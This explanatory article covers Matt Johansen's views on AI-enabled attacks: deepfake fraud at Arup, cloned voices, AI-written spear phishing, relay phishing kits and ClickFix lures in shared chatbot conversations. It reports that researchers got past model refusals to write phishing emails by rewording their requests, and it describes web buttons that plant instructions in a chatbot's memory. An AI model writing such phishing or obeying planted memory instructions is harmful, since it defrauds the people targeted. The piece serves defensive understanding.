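# Matt Johansen on AI-enabled attacks: deepfake fraud, AI phishing and criminal use of language models

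## Who Matt Johansen is and what he thinks AI changes

Matt Johansen is a security practitioner who writes *Vulnerable U*, a weekly cybersecurity newsletter, and discusses the same news on live video. Much of that news is now about generative AI (software that produces text, code, sound or pictures on request) and how criminals and governments use it. Johansen thinks AI makes attackers more productive, but he doesn't think it has changed how most of them get in, which is by logging in with stolen access or fooling somebody.

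Matt Johansen's background is in defensive security. In Decipher's *Matt Johansen*, a podcast interview with Dennis Fisher, he described how he went from beginner to senior security jobs at WhiteHat, which tested websites for flaws, then at Bank of America and Reddit. His first conference talk, at Black Hat and DEF CON in 2011, was about the security of Chrome extensions, the add-ons people install in a browser. Park (2026) quotes him in *What we learned from 'Security Theater vs. Security That Works'* as saying that he could give the talk today almost unchanged. This is fairly typical of Johansen, who expects old problems to persist after the headlines about new ones fade.

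Johansen started the newsletter in February 2023, and on 20 February 2026 he marked three years of Friday issues without a gap (Vulnerable U, 2026). The name is a pun that reflects his view of the profession. In Vulnerable U's *Find Strength in Weakness*, his welcome note to readers, he wrote that people in security feel pressed to look infallible and would build better defences if they admitted what they don't know. A typical issue opens with a personal note, then covers the week's stories with a paragraph or two of opinion on each. He puts the readership at more than 32,000 security chiefs, founders and hackers. The Vulnerable U website gives its figures as 33,000 subscribers and over 300,000 followers.

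The newsletter carries vendor sponsorship. All four issues from 13 February to 6 March 2026 open with a sponsor's logo (runZero, Prowler, then Palo Alto Networks twice), and advertisements marked with an asterisk and the word "Sponsored" appear among the news items. The business also sells marketing services to security companies. It sells security-awareness training as well, although Johansen doubts that the usual advice to users works.

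His fullest statement on AI also came through a vendor. Push Security, which sells browser protection, hosted a webcast between Johansen and its field CTO, Mark Orlando, and Daniel Park of Push published a recap on 21 May 2026. The headings and most of the statistics are Park's, which matters because Push profits when customers conclude that attackers come in through the browser.

### What "AI-enabled" can mean

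A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text and code. It can answer questions and write text or code on request. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out a series of steps rather than only give advice. Attackers can use either one against people or software.

Social engineering means getting access or money by deceiving people rather than by breaking software. Phishing is social engineering by message, in which the attacker tricks someone into giving up credentials or money, or into running harmful software. In ClickFix, a newer family of attacks, the attacker persuades users to paste a harmful command into their own computers. A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person, and a voice clone is an audio deepfake made from recordings of that person's voice. Attackers who break software especially value zero-days, which are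 flaws they can exploit before the software's maker has a fix.

When people call an attack "AI-enabled" they can mean at least four things, and they often don't say which:

- The deception was better. A fake recruiter's message read naturally and quoted a believable salary.
- The attack cost less, because a model did work that the attacker would otherwise have paid for or done by hand.
- It went faster.
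- The attacker did something that had been beyond them, such as writing a working tool in a programming language they don't know.

Uplift is what attackers can do with AI that they could not do, or not as cheaply or quickly, without it. Speed is the easiest of the four to credit to AI by mistake. Park cites Google's finding that the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Park attributes this drop to ordinary automation and a better-organised criminal market, which could explain most of it.

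A case that Johansen covered on 27 February 2026 shows how the four differ. Amazon had reported on a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which are network firewalls, in over 55 countries in just over a month. In Vulnerable U, Johansen called AI "a force multiplier for what appears to be a low-skill actor". The models wrote custom tools and step-by-step attack plans, so they gave the attacker some new ability as well as speed. But the attacker got in by mass scanning for exposed devices with weak passwords, and moved on from properly hardened targets. The uplift was therefore mostly in quantity, which is roughly how Johansen sees AI attacks in general.

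### Logins rather than exploits

In the May interview, Johansen said that "most hacks that we read about these days are actually logins". In his view, modern web frameworks, the ready-made code programmers use to build sites, have done more for application security than any security vendor, and as exploitable mistakes get rarer, attackers target accounts instead.

A stolen password is enough to get into an account without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If the account has MFA, the attacker tries to steal the session token instead. The website gives this token to the user's browser after login to keep the user logged in, and anyone who steals it can act as that user without logging in. Some phishing kits capture the token by relaying traffic between the victim and the real site. The victim enters the password and the second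 code, the kit passes both to the site, and the attacker keeps a copy of the token when the login succeeds.

Another version needs no fake page. In the 20 February issue, Johansen described a campaign by the group ShinyHunters, whose callers persuade an employee to open Microsoft's genuine page for connecting devices such as smart TVs and enter a code there. The employee then passes MFA as usual, and the software, working as designed, gives the attackers tokens for the employee's account.

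Park cites two figures that are consistent with Johansen's claim but don't measure it. CrowdStrike found that 82% of the attacks it detected involved no malware, and Google's Mandiant unit found identity problems behind the initial access in 83% of cloud-related incidents. However, an attack without malware may not have begun with a stolen login, and one would expect accounts to be the main way into cloud services in particular. Both figures also come from vendor threat reports, in which AI or security companies describe the misuse or attacks they have observed, and each company sees mainly its own customers and investigations.

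ClickFix also fits the slogan badly, because its victims run the attacker's code themselves, which is neither a login nor an exploited flaw. Johansen said in the same interview that every incident responder he knows is working on a ClickFix case. The looser claim that attackers get in through people and accounts more often than through flaws in code holds up better.

Johansen acknowledges that attackers still use exploits. On 6 March he discussed Google's count of zero-days used in attacks, which was 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. He told readers to expect between 60 and 100 a year. Nearly half of the 2025 zero-days affected enterprise technology, which includes firewalls and VPN gateways. He attributed a decline in attacks on browsers to better built-in protections.

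### Mythos and the "AI super hacker"

By the time of the interview, one AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, dominated the argument. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026) recounts how rumours of the model began with a website leak, and how the AI company Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that it had built the model but would not release it publicly, for fear of misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, the company's "urgent attempt" to use the model's abilities for defence. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, recalls headlines about a model too dangerous to release, thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

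People were alarmed that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws as well as find them. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the best models of a year earlier could spot a flaw but could not reliably exploit it. Anthropic compared models on progressively harder tasks, from reaching the vulnerable code to taking full control of the system, and only Mythos Preview achieved full control. It was also the first model to consistently break through sandboxes, the barriers that browsers and operating systems put around untrusted code so that a malicious web page can't take over the machine.

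Johansen answered that the companies building AI models "just trained them to get better and better at code" and that nobody had set out to build a hacker. He said the story that "the AI super hacker has escaped the lab" is "not actually what's going ...". In Park's paraphrase, the training made the models good at finding particular kinds of flaw, mostly in old code, and defenders stand to gain a lot from this too. Johansen pointed to Heather Adkins of Google, who had said at a conference that the company's goal is to eliminate all software vulnerabilities.

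The part about training is persuasive but not very reassuring. If a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking, then every company that improves its coding model improves a hacking tool too, whether or not it means to. And "mostly old code" describes the OpenBSD flaw much better than it describes the sandboxes. Browser makers constantly maintain and test those barriers, and Johansen himself had credited them in March with driving attackers elsewhere. His remark is a good answer to the fear of an AI acting out of control, but a weaker answer to the more modest worry that people who could never write an exploit will soon be able to have a model write one for them.

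### The price argument

Park adds an economic argument for staying calm. He says a browser exploit that runs an attacker's code on the victim's machine costs around $250,000, while renting a phishing kit costs about $1,000 a year and a bulk list of stolen credentials costs $15. The prices and the conclusion that a rational attacker will skip the exploit are Push's, not Johansen's.

On those numbers, one exploit costs as much as renting a phishing kit for 250 years. So AI could make exploits much cheaper and phishing would still be the better buy for an ordinary criminal.

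The comparison is rough because these are the prices of tools, and an attacker cares about the cost of each successful break-in. Many of the passwords on a $15 list may no longer work, while a browser exploit can work on many victims until the maker patches the flaw. The cheap methods may also fail for a spy agency that wants to get into one well-defended network. AI also lowers the labour cost of phishing, so cheaper exploits won't necessarily close the gap.

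Park concedes that AI may bring down the price of browser exploits, but he argues that Google and Microsoft can use it to find and patch flaws faster than attackers can develop exploits. That is plausible for two of the world's richest software companies, but it is less plausible that every maker of firewalls and VPN gateways could do the same.

### February to May 2026

Three months before the interview, Johansen sounded much more worried. "I think this is a freak out moment for me," he wrote on 13 February, after reading reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was finding software flaws at a level that had seemed impossible a few months earlier. He checked with Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's tool Buttercup had come second in a contest to find and fix flaws automatically, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Guido told him that Opus 4.6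 was doing "way better" than Buttercup. Even so, Johansen wrote in the same issue that he was not sure he belonged in the "full software doomsday camp".

Then Anthropic built the ability into a product, Claude Code Security, which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches for a human to review. Its launch sent security shares down. Gizmodo's *Obedient Traders Respond to Claude Code Cybersecurity Plugin by Selling Cybersecurity Stocks*, citing Bloomberg, reports falls of 8% for CrowdStrike, 8.1% for Cloudflare, 9.2% for Okta and 9.4% for SailPoint.

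Johansen called this an overreaction in his issue of 27 February. A longer post on his site gives the reasons; its byline is "Newsroom", but it is written in the first person and in much the same words. CrowdStrike earns its money by watching computers for signs of intrusion, which has little to do with rewriting source code. Companies whose whole product is finding and fixing flaws in code should worry. He thought the change was real for them, because vendors had tried for more than a decade to build a working "suggest fix" button, with poor results, and now a model could write the fix.

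Johansen had a commercial reason to speak well of the sector, because Palo Alto Networks, whose shares he listed among those that fell, sponsored that issue. But *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that investors had confused checking code during development with the security business as a whole.

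The same post contains the best objection to his later optimism about defenders. For a flaw to be fixed, he wrote, the software's maker must still exist and be willing to act. Someone has to report the flaw properly, then write, test and distribute a patch, and every organisation that runs the software has to weigh the risk of installing the patch and then install it. AI speeds up the first steps and leaves the rest to people. An attacker with the same model needs only the flaw and a way to exploit it. In May Johansen said that defenders gain from AI too, and they surely do, but by his own February account they benefit more slowly than attackers.

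So his tone cooled between February and May more than his position changed. He already distrusted the way AI companies advertise danger, and was bound to see the Mythos announcement as more of the same. On 27 February, writing about Anthropic's complaint that Chinese labs were copying Claude, he mocked AI developers' habit of marvelling at how dangerous their own products are.

### What would count against him

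In his March post on zero-days, Johansen separated the thousands of vulnerabilities that researchers disclose each year from the few that attackers use. His claim is about the few, so another large count of flaws found by a model would not be evidence against it. A yearly count of exploited zero-days far above his range of 60 to 100 would be, especially if browsers made up a growing share. So would a collapse in the price of exploits, or reports from investigators that flaws in code had overtaken stolen access as the usual way attackers get in.

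The FortiGate case suggests a clearer test, because that attacker had AI help at every stage and still gave up on hardened targets. If attackers of similar skill start getting through well-kept defences, AI is adding to their ability as well as their volume of attacks, and "force multiplier" is too weak a term. An AI system that broke into outside computers with no attacker directing it would contradict his May remark even more directly, regardless of its effect on the statistics on logins.

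## Deepfake fraud: the Arup video call and cloned voices

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in January 2024, when criminals convinced an employee of the engineering firm Arup that the people on a video call were colleagues and persuaded the employee to send HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The criminals did not use a stolen login, exploit a flaw or get into any of the company's systems.

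### The Arup call

Arup is a London firm with over 18,000 staff, and the employee worked in finance at its Hong Kong office. PC Gamer's *Financial worker attends company meeting with AI deepfakes of senior 'colleagues'* reports that the fraud began with a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer (CFO), inviting the employee to a video call about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to *Feb 2024* (2024), a warning from UCSF IT to staff at the University of California, San Francisco.

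The call removed the employee's doubt because the several other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues, though all of them were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, The Decoder reports. According to PurpleSec's *Arup Deepfake*, all 15 went out in a single day.

The fraud was discovered when the employee checked with head office in the UK. This was about a week after the first contact, according to *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024). Hong Kong police received a report on 29 January and announced the case in early February without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

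Baron Chan, an acting senior police superintendent, said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. According to Hong Kong Free Press, he said the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue or interaction with the victim. A recording could still be convincing, because someone who joins a call of senior executives to receive instructions may not expect to say much.

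Some later accounts describe a more advanced attack. Brandefense's *The Board Meeting That Never Happened* (2026), a security vendor's article, opens with the Arup figures and then defines a deepfake video call as a live meeting with "real time synthetic faces and voices". Black & White Path's *When Deepfakes Cost $25 Million* also describes real-time video and moves the call to September 2025. Chan's account is better evidence than either because it came from the police force investigating the case, within about a week of the complaint.

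Unlike a recording, a live fake can answer questions. Hong Kong police advised testing suspicious callers by asking them to move their head or answer a question. Either request would probably have exposed the Arup call at once, but a good live fake might pass both tests.

Police had made no arrests in the case when they announced it. The six recent arrests they mentioned at the same press conference concerned identity-theft scams more generally, only some of which used deepfakes, according to TechRadar's *This could be the most expensive video call ever*. The investigation was still open in May 2024. The news reports from February and May don't mention any recovered money.

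### Which steps needed AI

| Step | Did it need AI? | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who works with whom at Arup | No | Very little, if the information was public |
| Sending a message in the CFO's name | No | Contacting the CFO at a known address or number |
| Staging the group call | Yes | Asking a question, or hanging up and calling back |
| Getting 15 payments made to five accounts | No | A second approver, or a callback before paying a new account |

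Only the video call needed AI, and it may not have been the hardest part of the fraud. Lou Steinberg of CTM Insights told IT Brew (2024) that he was more impressed by how much the fraudsters had learned about the staff, because "fake video, we know how to do". Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

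This kind of fraud long predates deepfakes. In business email compromise, criminals pose by email as a company's boss and tell a finance employee to wire money at once. Asaf Cidon, who studies cybercrime at Columbia University, says these attacks cost US companies billions of dollars a year (interviewed in Craig, 2026, *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready*). The Arup fraudsters added a video call to this scheme.

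However, this employee distrusted the message and trusted the video call, so the one step that needed AI was probably the step that got the money. This is the best evidence in the Arup case that AI gave the attackers a real advantage. It would be stronger if we knew that a phone call from a good human impersonator would have failed, but we can't know that.

The most useful defence is to confirm a payment through a second channel that the person requesting the money did not choose. For example, an employee can look up the CFO's number in the company directory and call to ask about the transfer. This works however good the fake is, because the fraudster does not control the real CFO's phone. The Arup employee eventually checked with head office, and doing so before the first transfer would have saved the whole sum.

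A callback can still fail. Cidon says the criminals behind business email compromise often break into a company's network first to study its finances and reporting lines. Someone with that access might be able to change the number in the directory. Fraudsters also discourage callbacks, which is presumably why the message to Arup described the transaction as confidential.

Requiring the callback and a second person's approval for every payment to a new account is therefore safer, because nobody has to decide whether the CFO looks real or risk offending the CFO by asking. UCSF IT similarly advised its staff to follow the normal payment process even when a caller says the matter is urgent. It's unclear from the police account and Arup's comments to Fortune whether Arup had such a rule. If it did, the employee may have skipped it, or a second approver may have been fooled too.

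### Six months of trust-building

Johansen seems not to have covered the Arup story. The two issues of his newsletter that followed the police announcement have no item on it, and he has no known comment from May 2024, when Arup came forward. Judging by how he treated the FortiGate attacks, he would probably see AI in this case as a force multiplier for an old method.

He covered related stories that month. In Vulnerable U's *#050* he described a service that sold AI-generated pictures of identity documents for $15, with a kitchen counter or bedsheet in the background. Journalists at 404 Media had used one to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. He also discussed a lawsuit that accused Citibank of failing to protect its customers from scammers, and remarked that banks and telecom companies find it hard to identify customers reliably over the phone. In both items, as at Arup, the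 weak point was the institution's way of checking who someone is.

He also recommended an essay by the writer Cory Doctorow, who had given his bank details to a scammer over the phone and lost a few thousand dollars. Johansen pointed out that Doctorow is tech-savvy and has given a keynote at DEF CON. A week later, in Vulnerable U's *#051*, he wrote about a personal finance columnist who had handed a scammer the contents of her bank account, and concluded that "anyone can fall for these things". He advised readers to stay on guard because scammers know how to play on emotions. That advice is weak compared with a callback rule, and by 2026 he had lost faith in this kind of tip.

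The example he chose in his May 2026 interview took the attackers much more work than the Arup fraud. Lazarus, a hacking group tied to the North Korean government, had been running fake-job scams. The attackers spent six months winning a target's trust and met the person several times at conferences. After that, they got the target to install a malicious browser extension during a Zoom call. Park doesn't mention AI in the story, and the in-person meetings are unlikely to have used any.

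So a patient group can deceive people very well without AI, but AI can still help fraudsters by letting them exploit trust that already exists. Lazarus had to earn a stranger's trust, which took half a year and people willing to travel. The Arup fraudsters impersonated senior colleagues whom the employee already trusted, and they had the money within about a week.

A government-backed group like Lazarus can justify spending six months on one target if the prize is large, but few ordinary criminals have the resources to do that. They gain much more than Lazarus does from a cheap way to impersonate someone the victim trusts, so AI probably matters least for the attackers who were already best at deception.

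### Cloned voices

Faking a voice is easier than faking a video meeting. DeFake Project researchers write in FlaglerLive that other researchers have cloned voices from as little as five seconds of recording.

Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, cloned his own voice with a free tool that runs in the browser and described the result in *Attack Technique*, a post on his blog text/plain. The tool took a recording of him reading a paragraph, downloaded just over a gigabyte of AI models, and then read aloud in his voice whatever he typed. He thought people who had heard him speak would find the results "pretty plausible", though the clone lacked his usual "ums" and misread some apostrophes, pronouncing "can't" as "can tee". He noted that an attacker could hide such defects behind background noise or a bad phone line. Because everything runs on the attacker's own machine, no company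 has logs that might identify them.

At its "high quality" setting, the tool took between 60 and 150 seconds to generate each sentence, which is acceptable for a recorded message but too slow for a conversation. Lawrence thought real-time conversation could still be faked, with more difficulty. In February 2026, Cidon said that freely available technology now lets him impersonate someone to their friends or coworkers in real time, by typing words for the clone to speak, and that the technology had not been very good a few months earlier. If he is right, a fraudster copying the Arup scheme today would not have to rely on an employee who asks no questions.

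In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who was using AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and sending text messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to the cable, as quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. US officials had not identified the culprit at the time.

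The impostor contacted five people, who were not necessarily fooled. AI was only part of the attack. The impostor also used a display name in the form of an email address, which anybody can type, and had to find a way to reach three foreign ministers on Signal. The voice was the easy part to fake, since a secretary of state often speaks in public. Checking through a second channel would help here as well, because a foreign minister's office can call the State Department.

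ScamWatchHQ, a consumer site, tells of a father named Gary who heard what seemed to be his son's voice after a supposed car accident. He was preparing to wire $9,000 when he decided to hang up and call his son, who was safe at home. The site is not a strong source, and a frightened parent could mistake a stranger's voice for his son's, so the story is not good evidence of cloning. Scammers were already posing as grandchildren in trouble before voice cloning was cheap, and *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, a podcast from AARP, the American organisation for older people, presents cloning as a new form of that scam. Calling his son protected Gary whether or not the voice was cloned. Cidon says he would do the same if his wife rang from an unknown number and begged for money, and he mentions that some people suggest a secret family codeword.

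Johansen's one clear comment on cloned voices, in Vulnerable U in February 2024, was about the volume of scam calls. US regulators had just moved against AI-generated robocalls, some of which had imitated voices to mislead voters, and he hoped the ban would have "some teeth". He wrote that he used to somewhat enjoy wasting a phone scammer's time, because the scammer couldn't cheat anybody else meanwhile. With a robot on the line, he was no longer delaying anyone. His point matters because scammers could already play recorded messages to thousands of people, but a fraud that depended on conversation needed a person on every call. Software that can hold the conversation removes that limit, even if each call is no more convincing than before.

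### How much money deepfakes take

The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims and counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, the centre recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of more than $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for all internet crime. AI-related fraud made up about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

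iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of this money, out of $8.6 billion lost to investment scams of every kind. The remaining $261 million or so was lost to all other frauds, including those that used cloned voices of relatives or, as at Arup, fake executives. One more fraud the size of Arup's would raise that amount by about a tenth, so a few large cases could look like a trend. AARP reports that older adults bore $352 million of the AI-related losses.

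The FBI's total covers losses from any complaint that refers to AI, so it does not measure losses from deepfakes alone. News outlets tend to overlook this distinction. Bacon (2026), in *AI is giving hackers an edge*, writes that Americans lost the $893 million "from AI-related crimes". A complaint can refer to AI because the scammer used a chatbot to write messages, or because the victim guessed that a voice was synthetic. The total then includes the whole loss, even if AI played a small part in the deception.

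Other errors lower the figure. Someone fooled by a perfect clone may never learn that it was one, and many victims report nothing. The bureau says its AI numbers may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the amount stolen in frauds that involved AI, but less reasonable for the amount that criminals could not have stolen without it, which might be far smaller.

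Other figures are also hard to use. Fortune (2025) put losses from schemes that impersonate public figures to promote fake investments at $401 million, but this covers only one type of fraud. In a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 British adults, cited by the DeFake researchers, over a quarter said that a voice deepfake scam had targeted them in the past year, though it's hard to see how most of them could have known. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported losses from scams of all kinds with estimates of more than $500 billion a year, so unreported fraud could far exceed any count of the AI share.

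Cidon told Craig that reports of criminals using deepfakes were still mostly anecdotal. Technology companies and their customers hold most of the relevant data, and no central body collects it. Cidon's group was trying to work out how to gather data on deepfake audio and video attacks.

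## AI-written phishing and the limits of telling users to be careful

The Arup employee suspected that the first message was phishing, and the fraud worked only because the video call was more convincing. A language model can improve that first message. It writes fluently in many languages, so a criminal doesn't need to know the victim's language. It can also look the victim up online and write about their work, for a few cents a message.

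People have long learned to spot phishing by its mistakes, but this method is now much less useful. CU Anschutz's *AI-Powered Phishing Threats* (2026), a university security notice, warns that bad grammar and spelling are no longer reliable signs and recommends checking the sender's address. Naama Ilany-Tzur of Carnegie Mellon University told IT Brew that after she published a paper, she began receiving personalised invitations to speak at events. Some were phishing, and she found it hard to tell which.

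### An experiment on 101 people

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked the link. The paper came out in February 2026, but the study used AI models from 2024. GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

The researchers recruited people around universities, offered them $5 and asked for their affiliation and field of work. They told participants to expect "targeted marketing emails", then assigned each person at random to one of four groups.

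| Type of email | Share who clicked | Attacker's time per email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI, with a human checking and editing | 56% | about 4 minutes |

The AI and expert emails both clearly outperformed the spam, but the study is too small to show which of the two did better. With about 25 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the AI emails runs from roughly 35% to 71%. The experts also had a different task, since they wrote a message about a cross-disciplinary project that would suit many researchers, while the AI wrote a separate message for each person.

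A formatting error may also have helped the experts. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked. That leaves 5 clicks from the other 13 emails, or 38%.

The AI's research on its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. Participants had made the search easier by supplying their affiliation and field, so a criminal with only a common name would probably do worse.

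The share of AI-written emails that needed no changes rose from 25% in the group's 2023 study to 71% in the new one. The paper's discussion instead compares the 25% with the 88%, which makes progress look faster than it was because the 88% measures research rather than writing.

Most models refused when the researchers openly asked for a phishing email, but simple rewording got around the refusals. It's hard to see how a developer could prevent such workarounds completely, since a good phishing email can be identical to an honest one apart from the sender's intentions.

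### What a click is worth

In the experiment, a click led to a harmless survey. A real attacker must still get the victim to enter a password or run something, then use the access before anyone notices and make money from it. The participants were also expecting emails from strangers, which probably made them more willing to click.

Heiding and colleagues had no good data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they used a marketing figure, the median share of clicks that lead to a sale, which is 2.35%. At that rate, the roughly 540 clicks expected from 1,000 AI-written emails would produce about 13 paying victims. To estimate profit, they multiplied the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to a payment, and $136, an industry estimate of the amount taken from one victim. They then subtracted the value of the attacker's time and the cost of sending the email.

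The paper's main estimate is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. The AI and expert emails got the same click rate, so almost all of the difference comes from saved time. For an attacker who could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the AI emails made $98 an hour and the expert emails made $1.20.

This ratio is unstable because the experts' profit is close to zero. If 7.9% of clicks pay, the figures are $342 and $9. If only 0.6% do, every method earns the attacker less than a job at a US wage would. Building the tool also costs about $16,000 in labour, so at the middle rate an attacker needs nearly 10,000 targets to break even. The estimate probably overstates profits because it leaves out the time spent turning a click into money.

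### "Out of business"

Johansen thinks the usual tips for users, such as hovering over links, checking the sender and looking for typos, have failed. "If those tips worked, cybersecurity as a profession would be out of business," he said in the May interview. Park adds that nobody can stay that vigilant in every interaction, every day.

A February article on Johansen's site, Vulnerable U, under the "Newsroom" byline, makes the same complaint about a newer trick, in which some companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons also instruct the user's chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft advised people to hover over such links and periodically review their chatbot's memory. The article argues that people who can't reliably spot a fake email from IT won't inspect a long web address, and that AI companies should stop letting a single click change what a chatbot remembers.

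Taken literally, Johansen's slogan overstates the case. Training that prevented a third of break-ins would be worthwhile and still leave the profession plenty to do. Ilany-Tzur's observation that awareness and the number of victims have risen together is also weak evidence, because attacks may have grown faster than awareness.

A better argument is that an attacker often needs only one person to make a mistake. If training cut the click rate from 54% to 5%, an attacker who emailed 100 employees would still get five clicks. Johansen seems to think training has some value, since his company sells it in two-minute modules based on real attacks.

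His comments on public Wi-Fi give a better idea of what he wants instead. On 6 March he wrote that the advice never to use it has been outdated for years, and that he logs into his bank from hotels and airports. This is safe mainly because websites now encrypt their traffic, which didn't require users to learn anything.

An AI filter might do something similar for phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails, including all 51 AI-written ones from the experiment. GPT-4o caught only 15% of those 51, so the choice of model matters a lot. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included just 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in 20, which would be intolerable in an office, would still let all 18 through about 40% of the time.

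### Kits that relay the login

Criminals who run large phishing campaigns often rent the technical part. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a kit that rented for $350 a month, about four times the price in Park's comparison. Messages from its customers reached over 500,000 organisations a month before Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the service. According to Elastic's *Detecting Tycoon 2FA AiTM attacks across Entra ID and Google Workspace*, the kit at its peak accounted for roughly 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked.

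Like other relay kits, Tycoon2FA gets past ordinary MFA by relaying the victim's login to the real service and keeping the session token. The victim first completes a test that keeps out automated scanners, then sees a copy of a Microsoft or Google login page that repeats the real service's MFA request. Changing the password afterwards doesn't lock the attacker out unless someone also ends the open sessions.

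Good writing only helps get the victim to the fake page, and doesn't help the kit steal the session. That help can still be a large advantage, judging by the gap between 12% and 54% in the experiment. Tycoon2FA's customers used ready-made templates about voicemail, shared documents, HR updates and similar topics. They also often sent emails from hacked accounts in existing conversations. Checking the sender's address doesn't catch these emails, because the address is genuine.

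Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant MFA, such as security keys and passkeys. A passkey works only at the web address where the user registered it, so the browser won't offer it to a fake page, even if the page has fooled the user. Johansen argues for this kind of control.

Johansen doesn't expect stronger authentication to end phishing. He described how attackers took over phone numbers to get codes sent by text message, then sent app prompts until a tired user approved one, and then built relay kits. Passkeys are better than text codes or app prompts, but Park reports that companies are adopting them slowly and unevenly. Mark Orlando of Push said that every organisation he talks to is still "rolling out" MFA of any kind.

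Passkeys also fail against the ShinyHunters phone calls, because those victims log in on Microsoft's genuine page. Johansen advised companies to disable that type of login if they don't need it, which again requires nothing from users. If an attacker gets in, he wants defenders to contain the intrusion within about 30 minutes. This can be difficult. He recalled revoking an employee's central login token and finding 200 sessions still live in other applications.

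### Harmful instructions on ChatGPT's own site

ClickFix began with fake CAPTCHA tests that told users to paste a command into Windows. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) reported that the technique had grown more popular over the previous year. In February 2026, Johansen wrote that it must be "incredibly successful" to be evolving so fast.

His favourite example starts with a Mac owner who searches for a way to free up disk space. The top result is the attackers' advertisement, which opens a conversation on the real ChatGPT website. The attackers created this conversation and made it public with the site's sharing feature. It looks like helpful technical advice, but when the user pastes its commands into the Mac's terminal (the window for typing instructions to the computer), they install malware.

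Other researchers have documented the same trick. TechRadar's *New MacOS malware exploits trusted AI and search tools* reports that the security company Huntress found it on ChatGPT and Grok, and that the malware was AMOS, which steals information from Macs. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) describes a version from May that used shared conversations on Claude's official site and targeted people who wanted to install Claude.

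The attackers mainly used the chatbot for its reputation, since they could easily have written the instructions themselves. Microsoft found similar disk-space instructions on ordinary blogs and other sites where users post content, so the scheme doesn't depend on AI. A page on ChatGPT's own domain is probably more persuasive than an unknown blog because people trust the domain more.

The usual tips help very little here. There is no sender to check, hovering over the link would show a genuine address, and the user already intended to paste commands.

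Kaspersky described a variant that offered a fake installer for ChatGPT's Atlas browser, and wrote that a "careful user" would immediately recognise a stranger's shared conversation. That is true of people who know that shared conversations exist, but someone who has to look up how to free disk space may well not know. Johansen contrasted commenters who ask who would fall for ClickFix with the incident responders busy cleaning up after it.

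Platforms and employers can do more. Google could vet advertisements better, AI companies could put a prominent warning on shared conversations, and employers could block the terminal for staff who never need it. But automated vetting has limits. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a Mac ClickFix operation that had begun to show its harmful page mainly to visitors who appeared to be using a real Mac browser, which hides the page from many scanners.

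### Who becomes worth attacking

The best reply to Johansen is that cheap personalized messages change who is worth attacking. Under the experiment's middle assumptions and at the global average wage, an expert-written email breaks even only if each successful attack brings in about $89, compared with about $7 for an AI-written email once the attacker has the tool. People who were never worth half an hour of a skilled criminal's time could then start to receive the kind of tailored message once reserved for executives.

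The clearest field reports of AI-tailored messages concern people who were already valuable targets. Two "Newsroom" articles on Johansen's site in February 2026 drew on Google's finding that attackers use AI to profile targets, research realistic salaries and write convincing job descriptions. The targets were cryptocurrency developers and people connected to the defence industry. One of the articles ends with a point Johansen often makes, that anyone can be phished, and advises developers to do interview tasks on a virtual machine, which limits the damage even when the deception works.

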